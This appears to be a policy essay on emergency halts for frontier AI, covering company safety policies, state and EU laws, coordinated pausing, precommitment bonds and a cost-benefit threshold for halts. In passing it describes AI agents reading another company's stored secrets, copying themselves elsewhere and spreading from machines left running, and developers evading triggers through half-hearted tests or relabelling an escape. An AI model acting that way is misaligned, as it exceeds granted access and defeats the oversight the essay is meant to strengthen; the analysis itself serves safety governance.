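The closest equivalent to circuit breakers in AI is developers' own safety policies, under which a dangerous capability triggers extra precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 12 companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

Under one of these policies, Anthropic applied stricter security and safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. This is a useful standard of proof for a trigger because waiting for certainty would bring back the delay the trigger is meant to remove.

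Company commitments are weak because the companies that make them can change them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies pledged to publish safety policies and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Eight of the 20 never published a policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden of pausing, and its competitors may still create the danger it hoped to prevent.

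Laws in California and, from 2027, New York require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The developer chooses the thresholds and measures, and can revise them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define risk levels based on what their models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. Those that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

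Zhang and colleagues propose that China make such policies mandatory. Chinese developers already have to pass a safety assessment before registering many public AI services. A recommended standard lists 31 risks to check, mostly related to content, discrimination and individual rights. Under the proposal, each developer would also have to set several thresholds above its current model's abilities and name the precautions for each. Officials could refuse to register a service without such a policy, which is a stronger check than most Western developers face. But registration happens before a public launch, so it could miss a model that causes harm inside a laboratory, as OpenAI's did.

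| Commitment | Is it binding? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|
| US market circuit breakers | Yes, under exchange rules that the SEC approves | Exchanges and the SEC |
| Seoul pledges | No | Outside groups that count who has kept them |
| A developer's own safety policy | Only where a law or code requires the developer to follow it | Mostly the developer |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, but the developer writes the policy | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
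| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Yes, but the developer writes the policy | State authorities, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, though the AI Act's duties bind signatories and others alike | The AI Office |
| Mandatory policies in China (proposed) | Not yet | Regulators, at registration |

Nearly all these triggers concern what a model can do, usually before release, and few cover how to respond once a model has done something. A company could follow its policy perfectly and still have no rule for what to do when its agents turn up on another company's servers.

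### Pausing together

If pausing alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, companies could agree to pause together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They resume once they have analysed the danger and met agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law.

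An incident could also trigger such a pause. Developers could agree, for example, to stop all hacking tests whenever an unidentified AI system attacks a company, until each developer has compared its logs with the victim's evidence. This rule would have applied from 16 July, three days before OpenAI's agents read the company's stored secrets, and the other developers would have lost a few days of testing.

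Competition law is an obstacle to joint halts, because an agreement between rivals to stop work can look like a cartel. Governments could reduce that risk by exempting such agreements or by ordering the pause themselves. The largest American developers have agreed to share information about risks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but stopping work in response to a warning is a much bigger sacrifice than sharing one.

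*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha) treats this as a free-rider problem. Everybody benefits when a company prepares for a crisis, but that company bears the cost of slowing down or keeping staff on standby, so each company prepares too little. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, groups that did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay invested far less in avoiding it, even though their members wanted to cooperate.

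Mengesha proposes precommitment. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, such as two cloud companies each counting on the other for spare capacity. To discourage empty promises, a company could post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

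The less likely the authority is to catch a broken promise, the larger the bond has to be. Suppose a pause costs a company $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm, of which the company would suffer only $10 million. Society gains from the pause, but the company loses $40 million. If the authority would catch a broken promise half the time, a bond of more than $80 million makes it cheaper for the company to pause. If it would catch only one in ten, the bond has to exceed $400 million. The bond therefore works best when somebody outside the company can see whether the trigger was met, but at present the developer usually holds the logs.

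Mengesha acknowledges that companies may also file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, but argues that even an unenforced registry would help, because participants would at least know what the others intend. That is plausible for companies that want to cooperate and have never compared plans, but a registry without enforcement would do little about a company that gains by continuing while the others stop.

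### When a halt is worth its cost

The test for isolating a suspect data centre, p × B > C, also applies to a halt, whether a person or a rule orders it. Here p is the probability that the alarm is true and C is the cost of the halt. The damage prevented, B, is the loss if nobody acts, L, multiplied by the share of it that the halt would avert, e. A halt is therefore worthwhile when

p > C/(eL)

If a halt costs $50 million and would avert half of a $2 billion loss, officials should halt whenever they think the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being true ($50 million divided by $1 billion), even if they think it is probably false.

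| Case | C | L | e | Halt if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $50 million | $2 billion | 0.5 | 5% |
| The halt averts less | $50 million | $2 billion | 0.1 | 25% |
| The halt comes very late | $50 million | $2 billion | 0.02 | Never worthwhile |
| A milder measure | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| A larger possible loss | $50 million | $20 billion | 0.5 | 0.5% |

People can easily overestimate e because switching something off feels decisive, and a trigger written with the wrong e repeats that mistake every time it goes off. A halt averts little if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or the thief has already left with the data. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an alarm is true. If they believe the halt would avert half the loss, they expect to spend $50 million to avert $100 million. If it would actually avert only a tenth of the loss,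 they are spending $50 million to avert an expected $20 million.

The cost of false alarms also adds up. At a 5% threshold, 20 halts cost $1 billion, and the one true alarm among them averts $1 billion. If only one alarm in 40 is true, society pays $2 billion for the same benefit. Officials can learn from experience what share of alarms are true. If they start with a record of one true alarm in ten and the next ten are all false, the record falls to one in 20, which is the threshold. Any further false alarm is then a reason for a stricter trigger or a cheaper measure. But a run of false alarms is a weaker reason for change when the possible loss is very large. With $20 billion at stake, the halts would still be worthwhile at one true alarm in 100.

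Repeated false alarms also make people slower to obey. If 40% of operators ignore a halt, the halt costs less, perhaps $30 million instead of $50 million. The threshold would stay at 5% if e fell in the same proportion. But an agent that can spread from the machines still running may do most of its damage anyway, and if e drops to 0.1, the threshold rises to 15%.

Making the first halt short is one of the best ways to reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose the $50 million pays for a three-day halt, and experts can tell within two hours whether an alarm is true. A false alarm then costs about $1.4 million, and only a true one leads to the full halt. Starting the halt is worthwhile if the chance of a true alarm is above about 0.15%, or about 1.7% if the experts need a day. Circuit breakers similarly limit the harm of an unnecessary interruption by keeping it to 15 minutes.

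How a halt ends should depend on what it stopped. A stock market reopens automatically after 15 minutes, and an automatic restart is also sensible for a probably safe service that millions of people use. A hacking test should not restart automatically, because the same agents could continue what they were doing.

### Gaming, blind spots and essential users

A developer that knows what triggers a halt can try to avoid it, for example by choosing an easy test, running it half-heartedly, or describing an escape as a configuration error. The exchanges reduced a similar risk by basing their halts on an index of 500 companies, since a temporary rush of orders can distort the price of a single product. An AI trigger could likewise combine several signals, including some from outside the company, such as a victim's report or a cloud provider's traffic records.

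Attackers could also set off a trigger deliberately. If a hospital's defensive AI shuts down whenever it appears to behave strangely, an intruder has a reason to make it appear that way. A rule that disables something useful should therefore require stronger evidence before it takes effect than a rule that stops an experiment.

Triggers can miss new kinds of incident. The market fell 9% when the rule applied only at 10%, and the capital rule did not measure Silicon Valley Bank's losses. Zhang and colleagues concede that safety policies mainly address risks that developers can anticipate and test for. A rule about biological weapons would not have caught the Medicare break-in. A trigger should therefore set the minimum response, and officials should keep the power to act when no trigger applies. Staff may also treat the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

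The strongest objection is that a halt may hurt people. A hospital may rely on a model to read scans, and the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models took a tool away from people defending computer networks. These losses belong in C. If $20 million of the $50 million in the example is losses to hospitals and defenders, and exempting them does not make the halt less effective, C falls to $30 million and the threshold to 3%. But every exemption leaves part of the system running, and an agent might be using that part.

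Companies and governments have already used narrower measures. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after the feature produced faulty pictures, but left the rest of the product running. In March 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the AI agent OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. Neither measure followed from a published trigger, but either could serve as the first step in a response agreed in advance.

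Choosing which users to exempt from a halt takes too long during an incident. The developer and the government could keep a list of essential users in advance, test whether their access can continue separately, and require hospitals to practise working without the model for a day. Even exempt hospitals would need this practice, because some halts will have to include everyone.
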